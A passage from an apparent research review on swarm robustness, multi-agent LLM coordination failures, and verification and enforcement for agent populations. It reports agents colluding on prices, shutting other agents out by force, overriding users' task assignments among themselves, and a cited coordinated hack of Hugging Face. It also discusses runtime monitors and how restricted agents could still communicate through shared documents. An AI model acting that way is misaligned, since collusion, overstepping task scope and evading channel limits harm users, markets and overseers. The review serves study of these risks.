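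The trials suggested that a swarm of N robots can't cope when more than about a tenth of them have failed, so k, the number that must keep working, is 0.9N. Adding robots would make the swarm more reliable if five working robots were always enough, but the number needed grows with the swarm. A larger swarm also takes longer to get away. Its width is proportional to √N and its speed to 1/√N, so the time is proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

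For M, they used eight hours, from another team's records of 13 robots over two years. They also considered robots that last 24 hours. Their formula gives:

| Robots | Time to get away | Reliability if robots last 8 hours | Reliability if robots last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 20 | 29 min | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 59 min | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 88 min | 0.11 | 0.94 |

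If robots run for eight hours on average before failing, a swarm of more than about 35 will, on average, lose over a tenth of its members before it moves away from the first failed robot. Adding more robots to a swarm that large makes the problem worse.

The exact numbers are uncertain because Bjerknes and Winfield tested only ten robots and the one-tenth limit is a rough estimate. The model is also pessimistic because it treats every failure as a motor failure, while the eight-hour figure covers all types of failure. Even so, the experiments show that redundancy doesn't make a swarm robust when a failed robot can hold the others back.

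More recent work supports a similar distinction. In simulations with up to 20 robots, *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found that swarms were as robust as expected unless too few working robots remained or other robots depended on a failed one. Robots that got stuck in corridors blocked the rest, while failures outside the corridors sometimes helped by reducing traffic. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) measures the effect of leaving failed robots in a swarm by comparing it with the same swarm after they have been removed. In its example, 25 robots deliver items in a fixed order, and a single robot that can't deliver its item can deadlock the task.

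Proofs can cover faults if engineers include them in the model. Luckcuck and colleagues describe work by Kouvaros and Lomuscio that added faulty robots to a model of the alpha algorithm to find what ratio of faulty to working robots matters. But engineers have to know which faults to add. Winfield and Nembrini note that no formal method exists for identifying hazards, so people find them by brainstorming and inspection.

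### How much 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a swarm completes 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the probability of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more is therefore hard to reconcile with the result, and testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, n clean runs give an upper limit of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean runs to support a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Five clean runs, the number of physical trials in the cloakroom study, would only support a failure rate below 45%.

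Some requirements are too strict to test this way. In one example from *AERoS*, serious collisions may increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. The swarm must normally have less than one such collision a day, so the permitted increase is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days.

The formula also requires the runs to be independent and to resemble real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that each situation must be as likely in testing as in operation. Three hundred clean runs with ten robots on a dry floor therefore don't give a limit for a wet floor or for forty robots. Thirty runs with ten robots can't be counted as 300 independent runs, because robots in the same run affect one another. Herd, Luck and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems*, proposed using simulation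 and statistics to estimate how likely an emergent behaviour is. A limit or estimate from simulated runs applies to the simulated swarm, so its accuracy for a real swarm depends on the simulator.

### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, most random tests find none. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) searches for starting positions from which a trained team does badly. A genetic algorithm tries 200 starting arrangements, then mixes and alters the two with the lowest team scores to produce the next 200.

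They also add a filter that reduces the number of runs. Each agent in these teams has a neural network that predicts future reward. Because the agents learned from a shared reward, their predictions should roughly agree. If the predictions differ a lot at the start, the agents may be about to miscoordinate, so the program runs only those cases.

| Method | Failures in a two-agent communication game | Failures when three agents cover targets |
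|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 1,250 of 25,000 runs (5%) | 1,250 of 25,000 runs (5%) |
| Genetic search | 2,691 of 25,000 runs (11%) | 5,166 of 24,987 runs (21%) |
| Genetic search with the filter | 1,008 of 4,444 runs (23%) | 215 of 3,648 runs (6%) |

The filter worked very well in the first game but removed most of the benefit of the search in the second. In another game, none of the methods made a practical difference. The filter can't detect disagreements that arise only later in a run. "Failure" here means a score as low as the worst 5% of random runs, which isn't necessarily dangerous.

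Similar searches can find attacks. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) simulates swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones and looks for false GPS signals, off by 5 or 10 metres, that cause collisions. Its success rate ranged from 28% to 100%, depending on the swarm and control algorithm.

A failure found by searching is as useful as a model checker's counterexample, because designers can replay it and fix the cause. But the share of failures in a search isn't the failure rate in normal use, because the search is designed to find bad cases. For the same reason, the formula for clean runs doesn't apply to a search that finds no failures.

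### Watching the swarm while it works

*Runtime monitoring* means checking a system continuously while it operates. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes it as a way to handle complex systems, but with weaker guarantees. Some monitors only detect a violation after it happens, while predictive ones forecast violations in time to prevent them.

*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* tested a predictive monitor outdoors on eight drones. Only 8% of 330 recent papers on controlling or verifying swarms included any outdoor experiments. An operator ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The monitor detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and the drones braked in time. These were not independent trials, because whole groups of drones flew towards the same point together, so the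 result is weaker evidence than 140 independent trials, which would support a miss rate below about 2%.

The simulator modelled a perfect network, but during the flights only about 60% of the expected messages arrived. At that rate, the paper gives a 99% probability (1 − 0.4⁵) that at least one of five messages gets through. This calculation treats losses as independent, but interference that blocks one message may well block the next. The theoretical limit of 3,968 drones also accounts only for computing time. According to the paper, the radio network is likely to become overloaded with far fewer drones.

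Monitoring a goal of the whole swarm is harder than monitoring pairs of drones. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) proposes a three-tier system that extends safety monitoring from single agents to a swarm on reconnaissance missions. When the goal is to keep the swarm connected, however, the monitor depends on the same links whose loss it has to detect. If a base station can reach only 12 of its 20 robots, it can detect a problem but cannot determine whether the other eight have broken down or are working together out of range.

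## How do groups of AI agents miss goals that each member could serve?

A swarm can fail because a robot breaks down or a message gets lost. A group of LLM agents can also miss its goal when every member works properly and the group has all the information it needs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide such failures into three kinds:

- *Miscoordination*: the agents have the same goal and still don't achieve it.
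- *Conflict*: agents with different goals fail to cooperate, so they end up with a result that could have been better for some of them and worse for none.
- *Collusion*: agents cooperate where they should compete, as when sellers jointly keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that a single AI system would pose in much the same way. Their rule suggests a check for each failure. If a single agent doing all the work would also fail, the group isn't the cause.

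### Four agents with all the facts between them

One experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of the company's own Claude models, includes this check. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two investments or two properties, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but the facts favouring the right one were spread among them.

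Suppose candidate A for a job has three strengths, and all four agents know about them. Candidate B has four equally important strengths, but each agent knows about only one, and each knows a different one. Every agent sees three reasons for A and one for B. B wins by four to three only if the agents pool what they know.

Anthropic ran the test 400 times per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models chose it 17% to 36% of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in pooling the facts. Anthropic compares this to human groups, where people often don't mention a fact that only they know, or don't press it once the others agree with each other.

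The tendency to conform that De Marzo and colleagues measured in single agents probably contributes to these failures. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), repeated discussion moved groups towards the majority's view even when the moderator initially opposed it.

Dividing up work causes other problems. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few, often because the changes clashed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. All the games were bad, though, so merging most changes is little evidence that a group achieved its goal.

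Huang and colleagues found that groups divided work worst when their instructions were moderately vague. Agents with clear roles followed them, and agents with very vague roles sorted them out themselves, but half-specified roles made that harder.

### A queue that almost nobody got through

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues on a system with limited capacity. When they had no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

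An agent has reason to send requests more often, because this improves its chance of being served before the others. When all the agents do it, they overload the system. This failure happens only in a group, because a lone agent would have no others to get ahead of.

Situations like this are called *social dilemmas*: what pays for each member is bad for the group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied three of them, each lasting 20 rounds:

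- **Public goods.** Each player keeps a coin or puts it into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally. If everybody contributes, each gets two coins instead of one. But a contributed coin returns only half a coin to its owner in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64.
- **Collective risk.** Everybody benefits if at least half of the players pay to avert a disaster. Each player would rather let others pay.
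- **Shared resource.** Players harvest something that grows back, such as a forest, and can take a little or a lot.

Three small language models each wrote strategies in words, under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, and then turned them into programs. This produced 9,216 programs. Using them avoided the expense of asking a language model for every move, which made it practical to test groups of up to 256.

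Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of another user whose agent earned more. The table shows where the population ended up. Welfare is the group's total reward, scaled from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 | Public-spirited share, groups of 4 | Public-spirited share, groups of 64 |
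|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably did better because some of them, by chance, contained only public-spirited agents. If half of all agents are public-spirited, this happens in one of every 16 groups of four. Such a group does well, and other users copy it. For a group of 64, the chance of having only public-spirited agents is about 5 in 10²⁰.

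Groups made up mostly of public-spirited agents also missed the goal in the collective-risk game, by paying too much. The group's total is best when exactly half of its members pay, and any payment beyond that is wasted. The goal depends on how many agents pay, and an agent that can't talk to the others can't tell whether its own payment is needed.

The simulation assumes that users care only about earnings and that agents can't communicate or recognise one another. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast.

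### Three tasks that couldn't all succeed

Anthropic also asked three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Each task was reasonable, but no single result could satisfy all three.

The agents soon took one another's work for deliberate obstruction, and the conflict escalated. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model and recorded whether the conflict ended in a truce, ended by force (one agent shut the others out), ended with all but one agent giving up, or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most trials the conflict ended by force or never ended.

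The 98% includes some trials in which one agent first won by force and only later backed down. Not every truce was what the users would have wanted. In several trials, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers dropped their assignments. That ended the conflict, but the agents had decided something that was up to the people who had given them the tasks. In many of the other truces, the agents cleaned up and asked a human to step in, which seems a better outcome when the instructions contradict each other.

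### Sellers that stopped competing

A competitive market is a collective goal that the sellers don't share. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave them all the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched one another's prices to the penny without any direct channel, by reading the public listings.

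Anthropic calls both results collusion. Matching prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price if they undercut one another down to cost. A price that stays well above cost is the sign of collusion. Huang and colleagues found such prices among seller agents without a private channel, and warnings in the prompt were often not enough to prevent them. Older and simpler software can have a similar effect. Petrol stations in Germany began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites investigations that found margins rose 28% in markets with two competitors.

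*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a non-economic case of unwanted cooperation, in which OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

Preventing one kind of failure can encourage another. Communication might have let the agents in the job queue take turns, but it let the sellers fix prices. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson sees the same tension in training, where agents trained to work for a group may collude more readily and agents trained to compete may get into more conflicts.

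### Copies that choose alike

Agents that run on the same model and see similar text tend to do the same thing, even when they have countless options, and Anthropic traces several of its results to this tendency. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect, the agents settled on the same strategy, all defected at the same time and lowered everyone's reward.

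Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured the tendency directly. They asked 16 models and about 300 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner, and some had to differ from one. The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer:

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
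|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Copies of a model are therefore very good at choosing the same answer and fairly bad at choosing different ones. The models' written reasoning was usually sensible. When they had to differ, they looked for obscure answers, but two copies often chose the same one.

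There is a mathematical limit behind this. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, consider two agents that have to collect eight balls without communicating. If both reach for the same ball, neither gets it. Suppose both choose at random from the same set of probabilities. Then they collide at least one time in eight, whatever those probabilities are. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they have to avoid a collision with eight, six, four and then two balls left, and the chance of that is at most

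7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

As long as both agents draw from the same probabilities, changing the model, shared prompt or randomness setting cannot raise this limit. Agents using an ordinary reasoning prompt completed 41% of such tasks within ten steps. With the same prompt, they succeeded 97% of the time when each target required both agents at once.

### A group that is right on average and wrong every time

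A group of copies of a model can miss its goal even when each copy acts as often as it should. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, four copies of a model each decided, without communicating, whether to take part. The goal was for a third of the group to take part, and the loss was the squared difference between the actual share and that target.

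If each of four agents independently takes part with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. If they always make the same choice, all four take part a third of the time, for a loss of 4/9, and none do otherwise, for a loss of 1/9. The average loss is then 0.222, four times as high. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal the problem, because each agent still takes part a third of the time.

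This is close to what happened when the prompts contained a shared identifier, a long string of random digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol groups were unanimous in 91% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash groups in 88%, compared with about 20% if the members had chosen independently. Their losses were 0.21 and 0.19, worse than the 0.111 they would have had if nobody had ever taken part. The models behaved as if they read the identifier as a number and took part when it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, so four copies with the same identifier got the same answer.

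When each agent had its own random identifier, the loss fell to between 0.041 and 0.051. But it also matters where the identifiers differ. Some common identifiers begin with their creation time, and agents whose identifiers were created in the same millisecond, and so began the same way, took part more than 90% of the time. When agents shared an identifier, asking them to choose randomly and independently helped only partly, and 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous.

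### Where a mixture of models would help

Mixing models helps most when members have to do different things and their shared habits make them collide. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, mixing models cut unwanted agreement from 27% to 8% but also cut wanted agreement from 72% to 52%, so a designer has to know whether the goal requires members to agree or to differ. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* includes a driving test in which cars had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Two agents on the same general model failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one had learned American rules and the other Indian rules, they failed in 31 of 40, because one pulled over to the right and the other to the left.

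Different models can also tend to make the same choices. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice 91% to 95% of the time when the target was between a fifth and a third, compared with 53% for independent choices. Ezaki and colleagues didn't test mixed groups, but these figures suggest that mixing these models would help little.

It's often easier to keep the copies and give each one different information to act on. A coin or a compass solved the same problem for the two identical robots that couldn't be sure of meeting. For language models, a private random number works like the coin. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent one, and in all 768 answers the agents took part exactly when their number was below one third.

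A role can work like the compass, but a label alone isn't enough. Two agents called "Leader" and "Follower" still reached for the same ball. Yuan and colleagues got them to succeed in at least 99% of tasks by having each agent first work out whether a target needed one agent or both, then take the part its role implied. Better models may also need less help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model in games that reward them for making different choices. Several small models did nearly as badly as possible, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best result. The study tested the stronger models only in pairs, not in teams.

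### Where the fault is in the task or the incentives

Diversity helps much less when each agent gains by doing what hurts the group. In the job queue, a model that waited patiently would have lost its place to one that didn't. Willis and colleagues' simulation gives more direct evidence. Its population already contained three models and two attitudes, yet in large groups imitation still made selfish agents the majority. The remedy in such cases is to change the incentives, for example by charging for requests or limiting them.

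Similarity could even be an advantage in a social dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) formalises the reasoning that an agent facing an exact copy of itself does best to cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. But Anthropic's agents all defected, so being copies doesn't guarantee that agents will reason this way. Exact copies are also rare in practice, since even a different prompt makes a copy inexact.

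The agents with three programming languages behaved differently depending on the model, so better judgement helps to end such a conflict, but neither better judgement nor a mixture of models can make the three tasks compatible. In the four-agent discussions, the members already differed in the way that mattered, because each knew a fact that the others didn't. They needed a better way to bring those facts into the decision.

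### One mistake made many times

Some apparent group failures are individual failures repeated. If a model gives bad advice in one conversation out of a hundred, a thousand copies give more bad advice in total, but the model is still what needs fixing. Whether a failure belongs to the group depends partly on the goal. In Anthropic's fiction workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Each title is fine on its own, and the repetition matters only if somebody wanted variety.

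*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) falls somewhere in between. It simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. Each had to earn enough at one of three factories to survive, and could share resources with the others or attack them. Prompts strengthened or weakened one of ten human values, and the main measure was how much of the population survived over time.

Weakening every agent's benevolence made the community collapse quickly. This is partly the same individual failure repeated, since an agent told to care less about others will treat them worse. But the damage wasn't proportional to the number of such agents. Survival changed abruptly when about a quarter of all agents had weaker benevolence, or when about three quarters had a stronger desire for power. Testing one agent could reveal worse behaviour, but not how many such agents a community can survive.

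Values that sound good didn't always have good effects. Weakening respect for tradition improved survival, and agents with stronger benevolence flattered one another more. Zhang and colleagues made resources scarce, which made cooperation unusually important, and they warn that the tipping points depend on the model.

When a group of agents exists to catch mistakes, it can fail because its members all miss the same ones. Suppose five agents review a piece of code, and each misses a certain kind of error 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are copies that always miss the same errors, all five miss it once in ten, so the four extra reviewers add nothing. Using different models helps, provided they make different mistakes. Anderson recommends always running an AI monitor on a different model from the agents it monitors, ideally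 one from a different family.

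## What can be proved or enforced about a population of AI agents?

A proof about a robot swarm starts from the rules that each robot follows. Nobody can write down such rules for a large language model, so most work on verifying LLM agents assumes that the model may output anything, and proves properties of the ordinary software that decides what happens to each output. If that software rejects every payment above $100, the agents can't make one, whatever the model writes.

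### Two agents and one file

Suppose agents A and B are writing a program together and both need to edit the same file. Neither can change it directly. They send requests to a file service, which records who holds the file and follows three rules:

1. When an agent asks for the file and nobody holds it, record that agent as the holder. If another agent holds it, make the new one wait.
2. Accept changes only from the holder.
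3. When the holder returns the file, record that nobody holds it.

Programmers call this a *lock*. The record can name A, B or nobody, but never two agents at once. The service accepts changes only from the agent named in the record, so A and B can't edit the file at the same time. The same argument works for any number of agents. Proving a property for every group size, known as parameterised verification, is usually hard, but this proof is very short because it depends only on the service.

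The lock doesn't guarantee that the program is good. A might write a function that returns a distance in metres while B writes code that expects feet. The program would then be wrong even though both waited their turn and every change obeyed the rules. The service could also run a set of tests and reject any change that fails them, which would guarantee that every accepted version passes those tests. Software can enforce any condition that it can check before it accepts an output, but it can't check whether the program is good, and tests are only a partial substitute.

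The lock doesn't guarantee progress either. A model that may output anything may also never return the file, so the service needs a time limit. With two files, agents can also deadlock, as when A holds the first and waits for the second while B holds the second and waits for the first. The usual remedy is to make agents lock files in alphabetical order. The agent holding the alphabetically last locked file can then only ask for a later one, which is free, so at least one agent can always continue.

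### Checking one agent's actions

Fang (2026), in *AgentVerify*, applies this approach to the actions of an LLM agent:

1. Small pieces of code around the agent's tools and memory report every event, such as a database write.
2. A program translates each event into one of about 120 states.
3. The designer chooses rules from a library of 23 templates in linear temporal logic. One of them, □(shared_write → mutex_held), means "whenever an agent writes to shared memory, it holds the lock".
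4. While the agent works, a monitor checks the most urgent rules.
5. After the run, a second program checks the full record against all the rules and prints the steps that led to any violation.

Fang tested this on 15 scenarios with a single agent running on GPT-4 Turbo. The check after the run was 86.67% accurate, compared with 80% for simple conditions attached to each action. The difference is one scenario, which isn't statistically significant. The monitor that works during the run scored only 6.67%. Fang attributes this to violations in the harder scenarios being spread over more steps than the monitor's deadlines covered. That can't be the whole reason, because the monitor scored only 13.33% on the easier scenarios, where a violation takes a single step.

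The successful part of AgentVerify is therefore an audit that finds violations after they have happened, and only in recorded runs. The rules also need more care than their notation suggests. One template forbids deceptive answers, but somebody has to determine which answers are deceptive. Another forbids sending an email at any time after deleting a file. In Fang's example, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary, and the violation is supposed to be that no human approved the steps in between. The formula doesn't mention approval, so it would forbid the task even with approval. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the AgentVerify study's risk of bias as high.

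### Repairing a protocol before the agents use it

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, check how several agents coordinate, and they do it before the agents start work:

1. A language model reads the task and lists the agents, the locks, and which messages each agent may send to which other agent.
2. It writes each agent's coordination steps as a small program. Where an agent will have a choice, such as approving a draft or asking for changes, the program says "either … or".
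3. A model checker follows every possible order of steps and both branches of every choice. It checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the group never gets stuck, that nobody finishes while holding a lock, and that no message is left unread at the end.
4. If a check fails, the language model receives the exact steps that led to the failure and repairs the program. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the checker finds nothing.
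5. Each agent receives its part of the protocol in its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the list from step 1.

The "either … or" removes the need to know which branch the model will take, because the protocol has to work for both.

Xia and colleagues tried this on 48 tasks with three to seven agents. The first version passed in 30 tasks, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and no check took longer than a minute. All nine tasks that needed only locks passed immediately, because the model had agents take locks in alphabetical order to avoid deadlock. Messages caused more faults. In one common fault, a coordinator stops after receiving the expected number of reports, so if a worker's tool fails and the worker reports again, the extra message goes unread.

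Next, they compared four ways of running the tasks, with 432 runs each on the small model GPT-5 mini:

| How the agents coordinated | All objectives met | Stuck in a deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt, without the monitor's list | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator program handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
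| Shared chat room only | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Agents got stuck in 8.8% of runs even though a model checker had found their protocol free of deadlocks. The proof applies only while agents follow the verified order. The prompt asked for that order and the agents mostly kept to it, but the monitor checks only whether a message is on the list, not whether the agent sends it at the right step. The software does enforce the locks, and runs with the monitor had no lock violations, compared with 879 in the chat-room groups.

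Verification still helped with the part that relied on the prompt. On 15 tasks with the same monitor, groups got stuck in 31.1% of runs when the protocol hadn't passed the checker and in 14.1% when it had. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) also describes a way to enforce order, using software that prevents the model from generating any action that breaks a timing rule. The paper reports 100% compliance on its benchmarks.

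Strict enforcement can leave a group unable to handle unexpected problems. Groups with the mediator got stuck least often, but when a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator couldn't adapt and the last objectives stayed unfinished.

The checker also covers only a fixed number of agents and, by default, at most three waiting messages per channel. Its four checks don't ensure that the protocol suits the task. A protocol in which every agent stops immediately would pass all of them. This matters in practice because when the checker ran out of time on a hard task, the language model sometimes simplified the protocol, and some simplifications removed behaviour the task needed.

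### When the facts change while a model is writing

Locks have to cover reading as well as writing. Suppose agent A reads the shared file, spends a minute writing a new version, and then asks for the lock. If agent B has changed the file in the meantime, A overwrites that change without noticing.

Khan (2026) studies errors of this kind in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. Database engineers have known about similar errors for decades, but a language model can take seconds or minutes between reading data and acting on it, which leaves far more time for the data to change. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to write a flight request. Before it finishes, the traveller changes the date to 21 June. The agent books the flight for the 14th, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

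Khan calls this *stale generation* and formally defines three other errors. In a *phantom tool* error, the set of available tools changes between an agent's plan and its action. In a *causal cascade*, an agent builds on another agent's output that is later withdrawn. In *tool-effect reordering*, outside effects such as payments happen in the wrong order.

There are two classic ways to prevent stale generation. The system can lock everything an agent has read until the agent finishes, which makes other agents wait. Or it can let all the agents work and check, when each one finishes, whether anything it read has changed. If so, that agent has to start again. Khan proved, using software that checks every step of a proof, that a version of each method always prevents the error. Locking raised costs by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking at the end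 was much cheaper and added about 8% to the text processed in one kind of task.

Without protection, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions in three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks with the lowest and highest rates to be extreme, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in practice, but it does occur. Khan reproduced a related error, in which deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, silently lost an update, and verified a fix. Khan's proofs assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Models' output is normally partly random, and Khan claims weaker guarantees for that case.

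### Which assumptions of swarm proofs survive?

Proofs about swarms usually assume that the agents have finitely many states, that they are identical, that somebody knows which steps they can take, and that they communicate only in limited ways. None of this describes LLM agents well, but a designer can restore part of it:

| Assumption | Why it fails for LLM agents | What design can restore |
|---|---|---|
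| Finitely many states | An agent's state includes all the text it has received. With 100,000 word pieces to choose from, 1,000 of them can form 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts | Record only what matters for coordination, such as "waiting" or "holds the lock", and limit the queues |
| Identical agents | Prompts, histories and models differ | Give agents the same permissions. A proof that allows every permitted action can then treat them as identical |
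| Known steps | Nobody can list when a model will do what | Allow every step that the software accepts |
| Limited communication | Agents can write anything to one another | Permit only listed messages on listed channels |

Assuming that an agent may take any step works well for proving that something never happens, but not that something will happen, because the agent may also do nothing. The guards with neural networks had the same problem, since all the volunteers might rest at once. Nor can we prove how likely something is unless somebody measures the probabilities. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes software that watches an agent, builds a probabilistic model of its behaviour, and keeps checking that model while the agent works. Such a model can be useful, but it is estimated from past behaviour and may be wrong when the agent meets a new situation or the developer updates the language model.

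Communication is the hardest to restrict. TraceFix limits the messages that agents use to coordinate but not their other tools, so agents could still leave notes for each other in a shared document. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game needed no messages to coordinate, because they could read one another's public prices.

### Rules for the shared environment

A lock is one kind of rule that a shared environment can impose on agents. Other rules limit how much an agent may take (quotas), specify the form of its messages, or determine what happens after misconduct (audits and penalties). A *reputation* system lets agents see how another agent has behaved and refuse to deal with it. A quota of one request per second would have stopped the flood in Anthropic's job queue. But quotas and reputations work only if the system can tell agents apart. Otherwise, an agent could get ten quotas by registering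 ten accounts, or escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name.

*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports that changing only such rules, with the same agents and payoffs, shifted outcomes about as much as switching between very different families of models.

**Message formats.** In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), pairs of agents bargained either in free conversation or through a protocol with fixed kinds of message. In one version, software also checked each message against the protocol before it reached the other agent. Every negotiation with a fixed protocol ended in agreement. Free conversation already led to agreement about 97% of the time with one model and 93% with the other, so the rate had little room to improve.

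In their auction, the rules made honest bidding the best strategy but couldn't make both models follow it. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so an agent could never gain by bidding less than the item was worth to it. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, but the other did so in only one. In another task, three agents had to divide goods fairly, and only 4.2% of trials produced a usable result.

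**Audits and fines.** Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested rules against collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decided how much of two goods to produce. Left alone, such firms often divide the market, so that each one dominates one of the goods. There were three conditions, with 90 runs each:

- no rules against collusion
- a written ban in each firm's prompt
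- software that looked for signs of market division in public data, then issued a warning, a fine and finally a suspension, with a way back for firms that improved

Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and in 5.6% of runs with audits and fines. Milder forms continued under audits and fines, as the average level of collusion fell only from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. A written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

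The theory behind the fines is simple. If p is the probability that an audit leads to a penalty, S is the cost of the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, then collusion doesn't pay when

pS ≥ Δπ

For example, if collusion is worth 100 and audits catch it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least 400.

This experiment mainly measured how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, and the audits looked for the same pattern. Two firms that both halved their output of both goods would raise prices without changing either measure, so part of the improvement could come from firms switching to a kind of collusion that these measures miss. The experiment also involved only two firms at a time. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that many studies of this kind use two-agent markets with fixed protocols, which leaves open how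 well the results hold for large populations.

### Preventing crimes or punishing them

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared prevention with punishment in a simulated town. They rebuilt an earlier simulation, Emergence World, whose town had laws and a police station but no enforcement. There, a population of ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast became so violent that all ten were dead within four days. The new study used only Grok agents, as a worst case, and ran the town 79 times under different rules.

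With prevention, software checked each action before it took effect and refused crimes such as theft and arson. In 18 runs, it refused 341 attempted crimes and let none through. Working software would let none through whatever the agents did, so this result is evidence about the software more than about the agents. Prevention also requires a complete list of crimes, which is much easier to write for a simulated town than for the internet.

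With punishment, agents could report a crime after it happened. Reports were far easier to prove with a signed record of every action, and 92% succeeded, compared with 42% when they relied on witnesses. There were fewer crimes with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, though a result at least that good would happen by chance about 19% of the time if the record had no effect. Punishment didn't change the behavior of the agents that received it. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and some offenders took revenge on whoever had reported them.

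The fined firms and the punished criminals may have reacted differently because of their instructions. The firms were told to maximise profit, so a fine directly set back that goal. In the town, a single agent whose prompt had pushed it towards crime committed at least 86% of the crimes. The condition pS ≥ Δπ assumes that the agent cares about S.

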